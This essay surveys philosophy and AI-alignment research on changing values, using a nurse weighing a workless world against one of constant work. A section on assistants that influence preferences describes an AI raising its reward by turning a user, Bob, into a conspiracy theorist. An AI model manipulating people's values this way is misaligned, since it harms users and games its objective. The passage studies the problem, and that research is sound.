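The argument depends on the prohibition being narrow. A ban such as "Never let people stop working" rules out every way of life in which jobs are optional, so it amounts to an order to carry on as now. Yudkowsky's rule gives such a ban no special force, because the rule requires more consensus for a ban that excludes more futures.

He soon had second thoughts about these rules. In a passage he left in the essay, he says he had confused a good place to live with a good procedure for deciding where to live. He moved the rules about coherence and influence to the description of the place, because a procedure that needed wide agreement before every change might never improve on its programmers' first attempt.

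Yudkowsky was stricter about how people should treat other people. He argued that our forecasts are too unreliable, and our urge to run other people's lives for their own good too strong, for us to go beyond what a friend would readily agree to. He would not believe a politician who claimed to follow Fred's volition while Fred protested. His essay therefore does not support a government that imposes World A on unwilling voters because they would come to love it.

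### What "work" would mean

The nurse's case is harder than Fred's. His diamond is the same thing in either box, but what she now calls work may not correspond to any single thing in World A.

In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview on the AI research podcast AXRP, Armstrong uses the term *model splintering* for what happens when the features on which people built a goal no longer occur together. *Concept extrapolation* means extending the old concept to the new situation. In his toy example, an AI learns from pictures in which every smiling face has "happy" written on it and every other face has "sad". The AI then becomes able to change the text, and unsmiling faces appear with "happy" written across them. A rule about expressions and a rule about captions fit the original pictures equally well, so it is impossible to tell from the pictures alone which rule the AI's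 makers meant. Armstrong wants the system to notice that the features have separated and to produce several candidates for what its goal could now be.

The nurse believes that work is good for people. On her ward, effort, pay, usefulness and standing come together, so she can't tell from her experience there which of them she has been valuing. In World A, a man spends his days building boats that nobody needs, and nobody pays him for it. If she valued effort, he is working and his life is going well. If she valued pay or usefulness, he isn't doing the kind of work she believes is good. If she valued standing, the answer depends on whether his neighbours respect him for building boats. World B separates these values differently, because someone there who spends sixteen hours a day on a task that benefits no one puts in plenty of effort without being useful, whatever the job pays.

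Some concepts have one natural extension. For example, a car in a new colour is still a car. Other concepts have several, and Armstrong's example is temperature. The old idea of a hot day was extended one way in physics, where temperature relates energy to entropy, and another way in the study of how heat feels, and neither extension is wrong. "Work" seems closer to temperature, so the nurse may have to choose which of its extensions she cares about.

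Another of his examples suggests how she might begin. An AI learns to tell images of a zero above a zero from images of a one above a one. A human sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of every digit could also serve as a feature. Only new images, such as a zero above a one, show which of these features matter. The AI does not need labels for these images to learn which features can vary separately.

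The nurse has met cases like this. A parent at home works hard and is useful without being paid, while a consultant may earn a great deal for reports that nobody reads. If she admires the parent and not the consultant, her admiration doesn't depend on pay. However, all her examples come from a society where most adults need jobs. She may admire the lifeboat volunteer partly because he gives up scarce free time, and free time is not scarce in World A.

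Armstrong does not think that human value has a true essence to be found. He infers that extrapolation can succeed or fail, and that people need more experience of both outcomes. He counts as a success the extension of "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which went well beyond what the phrase's writers intended. The example is fair, but the people who call it a success hold values that came out of it. Physicists who extend a concept badly find that their predictions fail, but the nurse would get no such signal if she extended "work" badly.

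*Science-informed normativity* (2022) defines moral progress as restating values in terms of a better picture of the world, and credits science with most of the improvement in that picture. On that definition, people who believe in objective moral truth should expect moral progress to have few possible outcomes, perhaps only one, while people who do not should expect many.

### A small region where values make sense

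Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, notes that machine-learning systems often go wrong on inputs unlike those they learned from, and he sees no reason why human values should be different. He suspects that these values make sense only in a small range of possible situations and behave more or less randomly outside it. He thinks it would be a mistake to treat that random behaviour as somebody's real values and then try to satisfy it.

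If he is right, the nurse might have an opinion of World B that feels as firm as her opinion of a 36-hour week but is no evidence of what matters to her.

Dai's claim can be put in terms of stability to meet the objection that a person's values cannot be wrong by their own standard, since they are that standard. If the nurse approves of World B when she hears about the work first but condemns it when she hears about the hours first, and no amount of thought settles her view, then she has no definite value there to report.

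Another AI safety researcher accepts that quick intuitions may be hopeless in strange environments, but points out that people can also notice when a case is unfamiliar, slow down, and reason explicitly. Explicit reasoning has carried over well to environments very unlike those in which humans evolved, whereas the AI systems in Dai's comparison can fail on inputs very close to their training examples. Dai answers that reasoning is often wrong in the short and medium run, and that it may have its own trick inputs in the form of extremely persuasive but false arguments. Intuition and reasoning check each other, since people feel confused when the two disagree, but wishful thinking can bias both in the same direction.

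The track record is real, but most of it concerns facts and engineering, where failures such as a collapsed bridge eventually expose bad arguments, so it is weaker evidence about values. Dai's doubt also applies more strongly to some questions than to others. Many people have experienced parts of World A, in retirement or on inherited money, but nobody has lived as a software copy of a person. If World B is Hanson's em society, it is therefore much further than World A from anything that shaped the nurse's values.

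### Projecting a trend

A forecaster could extrapolate from how people's values have already changed, rather than imagine what reflection would do to them. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a set of tests for AI training methods that extrapolate in this way. They feared that AI systems trained on present opinion would help to entrench it, including its blind spots.

They collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022. They then further trained versions of the language model Llama 3 on the texts of each of the nine centuries, to stand in for the people of that time. When a user asks how God and the king are related, the 13th-century model replies that God is the ultimate ruler and the king is accountable to him, while the 21st-century model replies that it depends on the culture and the religion.

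Each stand-in answers the same moral questions by choosing between two replies, which the program codes as +1 and −1. The simplest projection draws a straight line through the last two centuries. If *v*ₙ is the latest answer, the forecast for the next century is

*v*ₙ₊₁ = 2*v*ₙ − *v*ₙ₋₁

As an invented example, suppose the question is whether a person with enough to live on ought to work, and the 18th-century model outputs "no" (−1) while the 19th-century model outputs "yes" (+1). The forecast for the 20th century is 2 × 1 − (−1) = 3. The sign gives the direction and the size gives the strength, so the program puts three copies of the "yes" answer into the new AI's training data, where the limit is five copies. If both models had output "yes", the forecast would be 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, unchanged from the 19th century.

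A more elaborate version fits a curve to the last three centuries and looks two centuries ahead. Its forecast is six times the latest answer, minus eight times the one before, plus three times the one before that. (These figures follow the formula in the paper's appendix. The condition in its main text would give a curve one degree lower.) If yes counts as 1 and no as −1, the forecast for the answers no, yes, yes is 6 − 8 − 3 = −5. Opinion changed once and then held steady for a century, yet the method predicts a sharp swing back because a parabola through those three points bends downwards.

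One test scored each method out of 45 by how closely the resulting AI matched the stand-ins, giving more weight to later centuries. The method with the best score, 31.7, made no forecast and retrained the AI on each century's preferences in turn. Under a different training technique, forecasting with a curve scored higher than this method (29.5 against 23.3). Forecasting with a straight line did not come first in any of the tests.

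Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory and far from conclusive. The texts are mostly English, and the stand-ins reflect historical trends only to a limited extent. Each stand-in began as a modern language model, so even the 13th-century one had been trained on a great deal of later writing. The team later trained a second set of stand-ins, hoping to capture historical values better, and opened a public leaderboard for other researchers' methods.

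Even a perfect forecast would not show that the change was for the better. The formula contains nothing about why people changed their minds. If people had grown crueller over several centuries, it would project more cruelty. Qiu and colleagues deliberately assume nothing about which way values should move, yet their tests count closeness to later centuries as progress. If the nurse learned that most people in 2150 will think jobs degrading, she would still need to know why. They might have found that people flourish without jobs, or lost their jobs to machines and made the best of it. Only the first explanation would give her much reason to revise her own view.

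Extrapolation can also project only the answers to questions that people already ask. A projection from answers about idleness could show people becoming more or less tolerant of it, but it could not produce the idea of a basic income in a society that had never thought of one. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which is serious given their view that new concepts have been a primary force in moral progress. They suggest using AI to help with moral philosophy as well as forecasting.

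### Would reflective people agree?

If reflective people all ended up with much the same values, it would matter less whose values a forecaster started from, and the nurse could ask whether her verdict was the one they would reach. MacAskill's collection *Better Futures* (2025) is about how good the long-term future is likely to be. One of its essays, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, examines whether people in good conditions would converge on an accurate view of what is good and be moved to act on it. It concludes that nobody should count on this.

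There are some grounds for optimism, because people with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good, and many of their apparent moral disagreements are about facts. Two voters may disagree about World A only because one expects its people to be lonely. Better information would settle that disagreement. Advanced AI could supply much more information and help people spot errors in their reasoning.

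Forethought replies that people now agree mostly about means. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter will both vote for hospitals. If each had enough power to build whatever world they wanted, the first may aim for undifferentiated bliss, in which people have hardly any preferences left to satisfy. Similarly, the nurse might campaign for shorter shifts because she wants to be a better nurse, and a colleague might join her because he wants to stop nursing, but in World A they would no longer agree.

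People also have reasons to conform. The Mormon church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president, under intense pressure from the United States government, announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Their outward agreement became sincere, but it did not result from free reflection. People have also reflected very little so far, so the similarity of their values now is weak evidence that they would agree after much more reflection.

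The spread of liberal values over recent centuries may not show that people are gradually discovering the truth because, as Forethought points out, people today will naturally approve of a process that led to their own values. The spread may have been a single contingent event, and a different industrial power would have spread different values. Or industrial economies may reward liberal attitudes, in which case the trend could stop once human labour has no economic value. This second possibility applies directly to World A, where the economic conditions behind the nurse's attitudes would be gone.

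The essay's main argument is that people may not come to share the same values, whether or not there is an objective moral truth. If there is one, most people may find it alien, so they might learn it without being moved by it, or avoid learning it for fear of being moved. If there is none, reflection involves too many choices for different people to reach the same values. Besides the choices Carlsmith raised about how to reflect, they would have to agree on which experiences are best and how to trade one good against another. People could be consistent and well informed and still disagree about all of these.

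The forum post *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* objects that the essay assumes people reach correct moral views through reflection, if they reach them at all. This is a good objection. People might instead learn what is good through some moral sense, or by living differently, in which case a year in World A could teach the nurse something that a century of thinking about it would not. But this makes convergence more likely only if experience would teach different people the same thing.

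People also disagree about whether distant values should resemble ours. A contributor to *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts those who think a great future must be recognisably human in its values with those who think it must be radically different. To the first group, a future run by AI successors might seem empty (the word the nurse used about World A), even after much moral reflection and with nothing in it that offends us.

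Forethought is more hopeful about compromise than about convergence. If most people want an ordinary pleasant world and a few want something stranger on a huge scale, the majority could have our galaxy and the minority could have everything beyond it. People who prefer World A and people who prefer World B might likewise each get the world they want. Such a bargain could let them live in peace without showing whose judgement was sound.

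Forethought's question requires closer agreement than the nurse's. The essay assumes that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best one, so small remaining disagreements matter a lot. The nurse's question requires only a rough comparison between World A and her present life, and people might agree on that while disagreeing about the best possible use of a galaxy. Agreement seems most likely where a judgment depends on facts, such as whether people in World A are lonely, and least likely on how much it matters to be needed.

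## Formal models of choice when values will change

The nurse may never work out through reflection how much it matters to be needed, but she may have to choose anyway. If an aunt left her enough money to stop work for good, she would have a real choice between a working life and a leisured one, though she would not be in World A, since most people around her would still have jobs.

In standard decision theory, a person deciding whether to stop working lists the ways each option could turn out and assigns each outcome a *utility*, a number for how much she values it. She multiplies each utility by the probability of that outcome, adds up the products for each option and picks the option with the highest total, its *expected utility*. The method takes her values as given. If stopping work would change them, she has to decide which values to use, and she may not know what the later ones will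 be.

### Values nobody can know in advance

Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argues that for some choices people cannot assign the values that formal models require. Her example is deciding whether to have a first child by imagining what parenthood would be like. She compares the prospective parent to Mary, the philosopher Frank Jackson's fictional neuroscientist, who has lived since birth in a black-and-white room. Mary knows every scientific fact about colour vision, but she still learns something when she walks out and sees red. Until then she cannot tell whether red will delight or terrify her, so she has no basis for putting a value on seeing it.

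Paul calls such an experience *epistemically transformative*. Tasting Vegemite for the first time is another example, though it leaves most people otherwise unchanged. A *personally transformative* experience radically changes what it is like to be someone, perhaps by replacing her core preferences. Paul thinks having a first child is transformative in both ways for most people. A prospective parent therefore doesn't know how good the outcome would be or what she would care about afterward.

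Paul concludes that nobody can rationally choose to have a child, or to remain childless, on the basis of what they think parenthood would be like. They could still choose rationally on other grounds, such as needing an heir. Special rules for decisions under ignorance don't help. For example, picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad doesn't require probabilities, but it still requires values for the outcomes.

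The nurse has had holidays and sick leave, so she is better placed than Mary, but a tenth year without work may still be unlike anything she has experienced.

The blog post *My thoughts on L. A. Paul’s “Transformative Experience”* (2025) rejects the conclusion outright and maintains that people can decide rationally whether to try for a child. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, sets out a way to do it. A person can treat ignorance of her own utilities as she treats ignorance of the weather, by listing the possibilities and giving each a probability. In his invented figures, 30% of parents value being a parent at −12, 60% at 3 and 10% at 10. Someone who knows only this, and is sure that her application to adopt would succeed, can work out the expected utility of applying:

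(0.3 × −12) + (0.6 × 3) + (0.1 × 10) = −0.8

She should apply if staying childless is worth less to her than that. She needs to know how much people turn out to value parenthood, but not what it is like.

Paul imagines Anne, who has always thought a child would make her miserable, having one because the statistics favour it. Paul finds this way of deciding bizarre because, in her view, Anne's own perspective plays no part in the decision. Pettigrew replies that Anne would be using other parents' reports as evidence about her own utilities, which is different from letting other people decide for her. The philosopher Sarah Moss also objects that rational decisions must rest on probability judgements that amount to knowledge, and that statistics about other parents don't provide such knowledge.

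Pettigrew's reply to Paul seems right when many similar people have already made the change. The nurse could ask other nurses who stopped work early, but she has nobody to ask about Hanson's em society, so any probabilities she assigned there would be guesses.

Paul's own solution is to base the choice on the value of discovery. The nurse would ask whether she wants to find out what a life without work is like, regardless of whether she would enjoy it. Pettigrew objects that this ignores everything else she cares about. Wanting to find out would be a good reason to take a year off, but a poor one for giving up her career.

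### An average of selves

Even if the nurse could foresee her later values perfectly, she would still have to decide how much they should count now. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Pettigrew suggests that someone in this position should think of herself as a collective of selves with different values. Her choice then resembles a group decision, which he proposes to make by averaging across the selves.

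He does not average the selves' beliefs. All the selves are trying to get the facts right, so the nurse can simply use her present beliefs, which already take account of whatever she knows about what she will believe later. On a subjectivist view, utilities have no such common target, so her later self would have a complaint if the present one used only her own. Pettigrew therefore gives each self a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The utility of a life is

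*U* = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ

where *U*₁ to *U*ₙ are the ratings that life receives from the selves who exist in it. If she is unsure how a choice will turn out, she then multiplies by probabilities in the usual way.

Suppose the nurse now rates a working life 8 and a leisured life 4. Her values will not change if she keeps working, but if she stops, she will come to rate the leisured life 9. Let *w* be the weight on her present self and 1 − *w* the weight on her later self.

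| | Present self's rating | Later self's rating in that life | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working life | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Leisured life | 4 | 9 | 4*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 5*w* |

Leisure scores higher only if 9 − 5*w* is more than 8, that is, if *w* is below 0.2. With equal weights, leisure scores 6.5 and she should keep her job, even though she would have been happier with her choice if she had left.

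In Pettigrew's own example, Aneri is choosing between becoming a conservation officer, which she now rates 5, and a police officer, which she now rates 3. Police work would make her value conformity more, and she would then rate it 10. If she gives no weight to her past selves, she should join the police as long as her present self gets less than five sevenths of the weight. Her later self needs less weight than the nurse's to justify the change, because it gains much more.

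### Putting two selves on one scale

The nurse's result depends on the assumption that a 9 from her later self means more than an 8 from her present self. Knowing where such numbers come from helps show what could justify this assumption.

Pettigrew uses a method that goes back to Frank Ramsey, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The best outcome the nurse can think of scores 10 and the worst scores 0. The score for a leisured life depends on which gamble between those two outcomes she finds exactly as good. If that gamble gives her a 90% chance of the best outcome and a 10% chance of the worst, the leisured life scores 9. The numbers at the endpoints are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer. Multiplying all the later self's ratings by the same positive number leaves her preferences unchanged.

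So multiply them by 8/9. She still prefers the same things and would accept the same gambles, but her 9 is now an 8. The leisured life scores

4*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8 − 4*w*

which is below 8 unless *w* is zero, when the two lives tie. Leisure never wins. Adding a point to all her original ratings would also leave her preferences unchanged, but it would turn the 9 into a 10, and leisure would then win whenever *w* was below one third. The recommendation depends on how the two selves' scales line up, and neither self's preferences settle that.

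Pettigrew rejects giving every self's scale the same endpoints. Suppose the nurse, some years into her leisure, hears of a pleasure far better than any she had imagined. With fixed endpoints, that pleasure takes the top of her scale and everything else moves down, so her 9 becomes an 8 even though hearing of it has not made her life worse.

He also considers looking for things whose value stays the same, such as chocolate ice cream. But the nurse always eats ice cream as part of some whole life, and if she values that life differently, the value of the outcome that includes the ice cream changes too. His solution is to compare changes in value with earlier differences in value. After her values change, the nurse might judge that her liking for a leisured life has grown by exactly as much as she used to prefer one holiday to another. Two suitable judgements of this kind fix the whole scale.

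People can probably make rough comparisons like this, but the nurse's result depends on a single point out of ten. She also has to predict a comparison that her later self would make. Projection bias, the tendency to overestimate how similar future tastes will be to present ones, could lead her to put the later rating too low.

Pettigrew's method can also give different answers when the chooser describes the same choice in more detail. In his example, someone is deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie. If the outcome is simply "becoming Sophie's parent", adopting scores 2 and not adopting scores 1. If it also includes whether Sophie is an introvert or an extrovert, adopting scores 0 and loses. The ranking reverses because the parent's values change along with the evidence about Sophie's character. Pettigrew's remedy is to describe outcomes in enough detail to cover everything any of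 the selves will ever care about. To do this, the nurse would have to know what will matter to her after years of leisure, and Paul says a person facing a transformative experience cannot know that.

### The nobleman, the marriage and the baby

Even with a common scale, the nurse has to choose *w*. She could give every year of her life equal weight, but Derek Parfit's case of a young Russian nobleman shows why that may be wrong. The nobleman has socialist ideals and will inherit large estates in a few years, which he means to give to the peasants. He expects his ideals to fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to, which he does in middle age.

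If every year counts equally, the older man's conservative views prevail because he will hold them for decades. But many people think the wife should keep her promise. Parfit (1973) argues in *Later selves and moral principles* that being the same person over time consists in psychological continuity, which comes in degrees. If few connections remain between the young man and the older one, she can reasonably regard the older man as somebody else, who cannot release her from a promise she made to her young husband. By the same reasoning, the young man's commitments bind the older man less.

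The older man may also have learned something. If he has discovered that the peasants would lose the land to moneylenders within a year, his wife should listen to him because of that evidence, however much weight his wishes deserve. The weights are needed only when his wishes have changed without new information.

In *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), Krister Bykvist considers someone who will wish she were single if she marries and will wish she were married if she stays single. Bykvist argues that how she would feel about a life she never leads has no bearing on what is prudent for her. Suppose she would rate marriage 4 if she married and single life 5 if she stayed single. On this view, she should stay single, even though she would then wish she were married.

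This would favour leisure for the nurse. If she stops work, she will not lead the working life in which she would have kept her low opinion of leisure. After settling into each life, she would rate work 8 and leisure 9. But she would still have her old values when she stopped work, so her present rating of 4 for leisure would count for at least the early months. Bykvist's view also requires a common scale, because the 8 and the 9 come from different selves.

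Elizabeth Harman argued in 2009 that a person can correctly predict she will be glad of a choice and still have no reason, on that basis, to make it. In a related case from Pettigrew, Deborah has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, a risk that a child conceived three months later would not face. She knows that if she conceives now, she will love that child and would not swap it for the healthy one she might have had. Her prediction "I'll be glad I did it" is therefore true. But she still ought to wait, because her gladness would come from a bond the choice created and would not show that conceiving now was the better choice.

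The nurse may also be glad whichever life she chooses. After twenty years of leisure she might be attached to her garden and her friends, and after twenty more years on the ward she might be attached to her patients. If so, predicting her gladness does not help her choose. The prediction is more useful if only one life would leave her glad, or if she can say what she would have discovered. Her gladness might also be an adaptive preference, one that has adjusted to the options still open to her.

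Later approval is an even weaker guide when someone else causes the change. Pettigrew discusses *nudges*, which steer people's choices without forbidding anything. One proposed test of a nudge is whether people approve of it afterwards. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein pointed out in 2019 that a nudge can pass this test by changing the values of the people it steers.

### Assistants that can change what people want

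An AI system that talks to someone every day has many chances to change that person's values. Designers usually train such systems to satisfy people's preferences as if those preferences were fixed. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what happens when preferences change.

Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process, a standard model from machine learning. In the standard version, a system takes an action, the situation changes, and the system receives a score, or *reward*. It looks for the rule of behaviour that earns the highest total reward. Their version adds a person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions, so an action can change both the situation and the standard by which she scores it. Sometimes no rule of behaviour is best by every standard she could come to hold, and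 the model then has no clear best answer.

In one example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates this at first and scores it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later exposure +100. If the assistant counts each step by the values Bob holds at the time, converting him yields a positive total by the third step.

The same rule would push the nurse towards leisure if the plan were long enough. Suppose she scores her first year off 4, because she still has her old values, and every later year off 9. A year of work always scores 8. After five years both lives total 40, and from the sixth year leisure is ahead. In a five-year plan the first year has a fifth of the weight, which is the threshold that Pettigrew's average gave. A designer who chooses how far ahead the assistant plans therefore also chooses *w*, perhaps without noticing.

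Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for simple cases with two possible sets of values, where a switch from one to the other cannot be reversed. If the average score after the switch is higher than the best average without it, planning far enough ahead favours causing the switch. Short-term planning has other faults. For example, an assistant that looks only one step ahead will serve clickbait because it ignores the trust it loses later.

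They compare eight rules for what an assistant should aim at:

| What the assistant aims at | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The highest total, scoring each moment by the values held then | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The best result by the person's final values | Ignores her earlier objections to being changed |
| The best result by her initial values | Can lock those values in, or make her later self miserable |
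| The best result by the values she would have had without the assistant | Cannot help her improve on those values, and may still influence her badly |
| The highest moment-by-moment total, with her values changing only as they would have anyway | Often leaves little to do |
| The best next step | Can still influence her badly, and is less capable |
| The best result by one chosen set of values, such as idealised ones | Somebody has to choose the set |
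| An outcome at least as good as doing nothing by every set of values she could come to hold | Often permits only doing nothing |

Relying on a person's initial values can be risky. In a case adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that followed his initial values would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

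The final rule in the table protects him because it gives every possible self a veto. The nurse's present self rates leisure 4 and work 8, so she vetoes leisure and the assistant leaves her in her job. If she were already living in leisure and preferred it, the same rule would leave her there. Doing nothing always passes, so the rule favors whichever life she already has, regardless of its merits.

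Carroll and colleagues find that each rule either risks influence that people would object to or is so cautious that it often recommends doing nothing. They conclude that designers face a trade-off between adding value only where nobody could object and making contestable judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable. Their examples are deliberately simple, so they show that each rule can fail but not how often it would fail with real users.

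The mathematics alone cannot settle those judgements because, as Carroll and colleagues note, a different story can fit the same numbers and reverse people's intuitions. Suppose Bob is sure he will hate music lessons, scores the first one −100 and comes to score the rest +100. Many people would now want the assistant to persist. Their intuitions differ because the lessons and the conspiracy theories change Bob's mind in different ways, which the scores do not record.

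### Limits on how values may change

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, respond by giving up preferences as the target, because they think it is unclear what matching a person's preferences would mean once these change or conflict. They would instead hold a general-purpose assistant to the standards of a good assistant, as negotiated by the people affected. A good human assistant might help the nurse look into early retirement without pushing for it. Such standards could rule out what happened to Bob, but they would not settle which life the nurse should choose.

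Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, keep preferences in the model and try to govern how they change. They object that the veto rule would probably often recommend inaction in practice. They see influence on preferences as normal and unavoidable, so they think designers should set limits on it. They also divide preferences into layers. For example, the nurse may want a lie-in this morning, want her wages this month, think of herself as a nurse, and value kindness above all.

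One of their limits concerns *inner coherence*. At each moment *t*, the model measures how strongly her layers disagree about what to do, *D*ₜ. It then adds up the disagreement over time:

*D*₀ + γ*D*₁ + γ²*D*₂ + … ≤ ε

Here γ is a number of at most 1 that can make distant conflict count for less, and ε is the most conflict the designers allow. Another limit, *reflective endorsement*, caps how dissatisfied she may be when she looks back on the whole course of events with her final values.

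Under that second limit, the later self's judgment decides. An assistant that had talked the nurse into World B and left her delighted with it would pass, just as Deborah would be glad to have her child. Kanwal and Tran also want safeguards against manipulation, and the nurse's protection would depend mostly on those. Their proposal sketches how the problem could be set up and does not include a test on users.

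The coherence limit could also block good changes. If the nurse stopped work, she might spend a year or two enjoying her mornings while still thinking of herself as a nurse who ought to be on the ward. That conflict counts towards the total even if it later disappears. A strict limit would rule out her leaving, so whoever sets the limit, ε, is partly deciding how much discomfort a change of values is worth.

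## Thought experiments: a world of constant work and a world without work

The nurse can rate a working life 8 and a leisured life 4 only by picturing each life and noticing how much she likes it. Thought experiments are a more careful way of doing this, in which someone describes a situation and asks for a verdict. Robin Hanson has written a book describing a world of constant work, and Nick Bostrom has written one describing a world where nobody needs to work.

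### How constant work comes about

In the *Introduction* to *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson starts from a single technology. He supposes that engineers can make ems by scanning a person's brain and building a computer model that processes signals as that brain does. A good enough em behaves much as the original person would, so an employer can talk to it and persuade it to do a job.

Ems work long hours because they are cheap to copy. To use invented figures, suppose an em costs $10 a day to run, counting hardware, energy and cooling, and can earn $50. Anyone who makes another copy gains $40 a day, so people keep making copies, which compete for jobs until wages fall to little more than $10. Human populations grow too slowly to push wages down this quickly, but Hanson explained on the podcast The Jim Rutt Show that factories could make ems as fast as anyone wanted. He expects most ems to work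 hard for half or more of their waking hours and barely earn enough to exist.

If the nurse worked half her waking hours, she would work 56 hours a week, only 11 more than she does now. World B, where people work for most of their waking hours, is at least as demanding as the lower end of Hanson's range.

Hanson expects employers to choose carefully whom to copy, so that most ems descend from the thousand or so humans best suited to em jobs. These ems would be workaholics who love their work and are as able and driven as Olympic medallists or heads of state. They would often split off a "spur", a copy that does a few hours' work and then ends or retires to a much slower speed. Hanson thinks they would see ending a spur as a decision about what to remember rather than as a death.

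Biological humans would lose their jobs and live away from the em cities, most of them comfortably retired on their investments. Hanson's future therefore contains something like World A alongside World B, though he says little about it.

### Could those lives be good?

Hanson gives several reasons to think so. Most ems would live in beautiful virtual surroundings, without illness, grime or intense hunger. They would remember agreeing to the purpose they were made for, and he expects them to feel more grateful to exist than people do now.

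He also argues that poverty would hurt ems less because nearly all of them are poor, so being poor does not carry the low status it does in a society where most people are rich (quoted in a critical post by the economist Bryan Caplan, Econlib, 2016). When the nurse imagines earning barely enough to live on, she may picture herself as the only person on her street who can't afford a holiday, but in World B nobody on the street could afford one.

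This reply addresses only the pain of comparison. A worker without savings also finds it hard to refuse an employer, even if the neighbours are equally poor. Comparison would also continue in Hanson's scenario, because he expects faster ems to have higher status and wealth to vary more than it does among people today, even though wages would vary less.

Caplan thinks Hanson greatly overstates how well ems would live. He asks why their creators would not use the threat of pain to make them work. Hanson had argued that employers in advanced industries hardly ever use pain today, which suggests that it does not motivate workers well. Caplan replies that free workers would quit if an employer tried it. Stalinist Russia and Nazi Germany readily used pain on workers who could not leave, and even Stalin's nuclear scientists worked in fear of execution. Hanson expects ems to have some protection,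 since all the copies of one person would form a "clan" that looks after its members. But he also lists torture among the likely fates of a stolen copy. The nurse should therefore ask who can leave World B, because she cannot learn this from its working hours.

Hanson tries to reassure readers by saying that near-subsistence wages have been normal for almost all animals, and for almost all humans until a few centuries ago. Caplan also objects to this, saying that a parent would take no comfort from hearing it about a child's future. He is right that a common condition may still be a bad one. But the history matters if the nurse believes that no life on such wages is worth living, because she would then have to say the same of most of her ancestors' lives.

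### Contented workers as evidence

Caplan gives the nurse one reason to doubt that she would like World B as much as its people say they do. He expects employers to copy the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics who have little personal life and never complain. Their contentment would then be no evidence that a nurse who wants her evenings with her daughter would be content too.

Copying also makes the workers' memories misleading. Hanson says that most ems would remember plenty of recent leisure, even though most of them work hard most of the time. Suppose an em spends 16 waking hours at the beach, sleeps, and then splits into 100 copies, each of which works for eight hours and ends. Every copy remembers two hours of leisure for each hour of work. But the 16 hours of leisure happened only once, before the split, while the copies worked 800 hours in total, so leisure made up about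 2% of all the waking time experienced. All 100 copies could describe their memories honestly and still give the nurse a false idea of life in World B.

The workers' moods might be no better as evidence. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage from his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) warns readers not to project their own feelings onto ems. The digital equivalent of drugs or surgery could easily change how an em feels. In an unregulated economy, their owners would choose whichever mood produced the most work.

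Surveys across the world find that people today are fairly happy, with an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4. Bostrom thinks it would be hazardous to expect the same of ems, because a mood that helped hunter-gatherers might not help modified minds in a virtual office. The most productive mood might be joyful eagerness, with ems working in mountain palaces or beside lagoons, or it might be an anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes. He imagines a worker with aching muscles on a steep treadmill, whose next break, more than 49 years away, will be death. He says nobody knows whether either would happen.

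If the owners chose joyful eagerness, the people of World B would sincerely say they liked it, though they might be just as sincere at the bottom of a mine. Their happiness would count for a lot if happiness were all that mattered, but the nurse could learn almost nothing from it about the rest of their lives. Bostrom allows that a world of constantly pleased workers could still be deeply objectionable.

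Bostrom had already raised a related worry in a 2004 paper, *The Future of Human Evolution*. Humour, music, dancing and games take time and energy, and they may have evolved partly because they show other people how healthy or clever somebody is. If future minds could prove their abilities with less time and effort, those that never played would get more work done and leave more copies. Play and leisure could vanish this way without anyone wanting them to. Bostrom presented this as a possibility and thought preventing it would take a power able to restrain competition everywhere. The nurse could therefore believe everything the first generation of World B told her and still fear what would come later, since workers who wanted evenings off would leave the fewest copies.

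People can know a scenario in detail and still disagree about how good it would be. In another Econlib post (2016), Caplan asked for ratings of several futures from 0 (hell) to 10 (paradise). Hanson, also on Econlib (2016), gave a 2 to humans carrying on without any AI until they die out naturally, and a 5 to reaching the em era. If biological humans then died out within a year, he would lower the 5 only to 4.9. Caplan was appalled. He was sure that Hanson would be horrified to watch robots kill everyone he knew, and could not understand why Hanson saw no need to reconcile that horror with his optimism about the distant future.

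Hanson replied that 0.1 is a huge loss if the future as a whole is hugely valuable. He also accused Caplan of assuming that only creatures made of certain atoms can be conscious or matter morally. Much of their quarrel is therefore about whether ems are people, and more facts about em wages or hours would not resolve it. Caplan's challenge still applies to the nurse. She may dislike a future when she pictures people she knows in it but approve of it when she thinks about it in the abstract, and she has no obvious reason to trust one reaction over the other.

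### A world where nobody needs to work

Hanson fears too much leisure more than too much work. In *Work, Play Extremes*, he asks readers what else would probably be true of a world if they knew only that its people mostly worked or mostly played. In the world of play, he imagines people so absorbed in games, films and drugs that they stop raising children and repairing what earlier generations built, until humanity dwindles away.

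This may be a sensible fear about the actual future, but it is not an objection to leisure itself. If machines maintain the bridges, people can play all day without the bridges falling down. The nurse's judgment of World A may include a similar unstated assumption about who is looking after the sick.

*Deep Utopia* (Bostrom, 2024) supposes that superintelligent machines arrive safely and people use them well. In the resulting "solved world", nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose, a condition Bostrom calls "post-instrumental".

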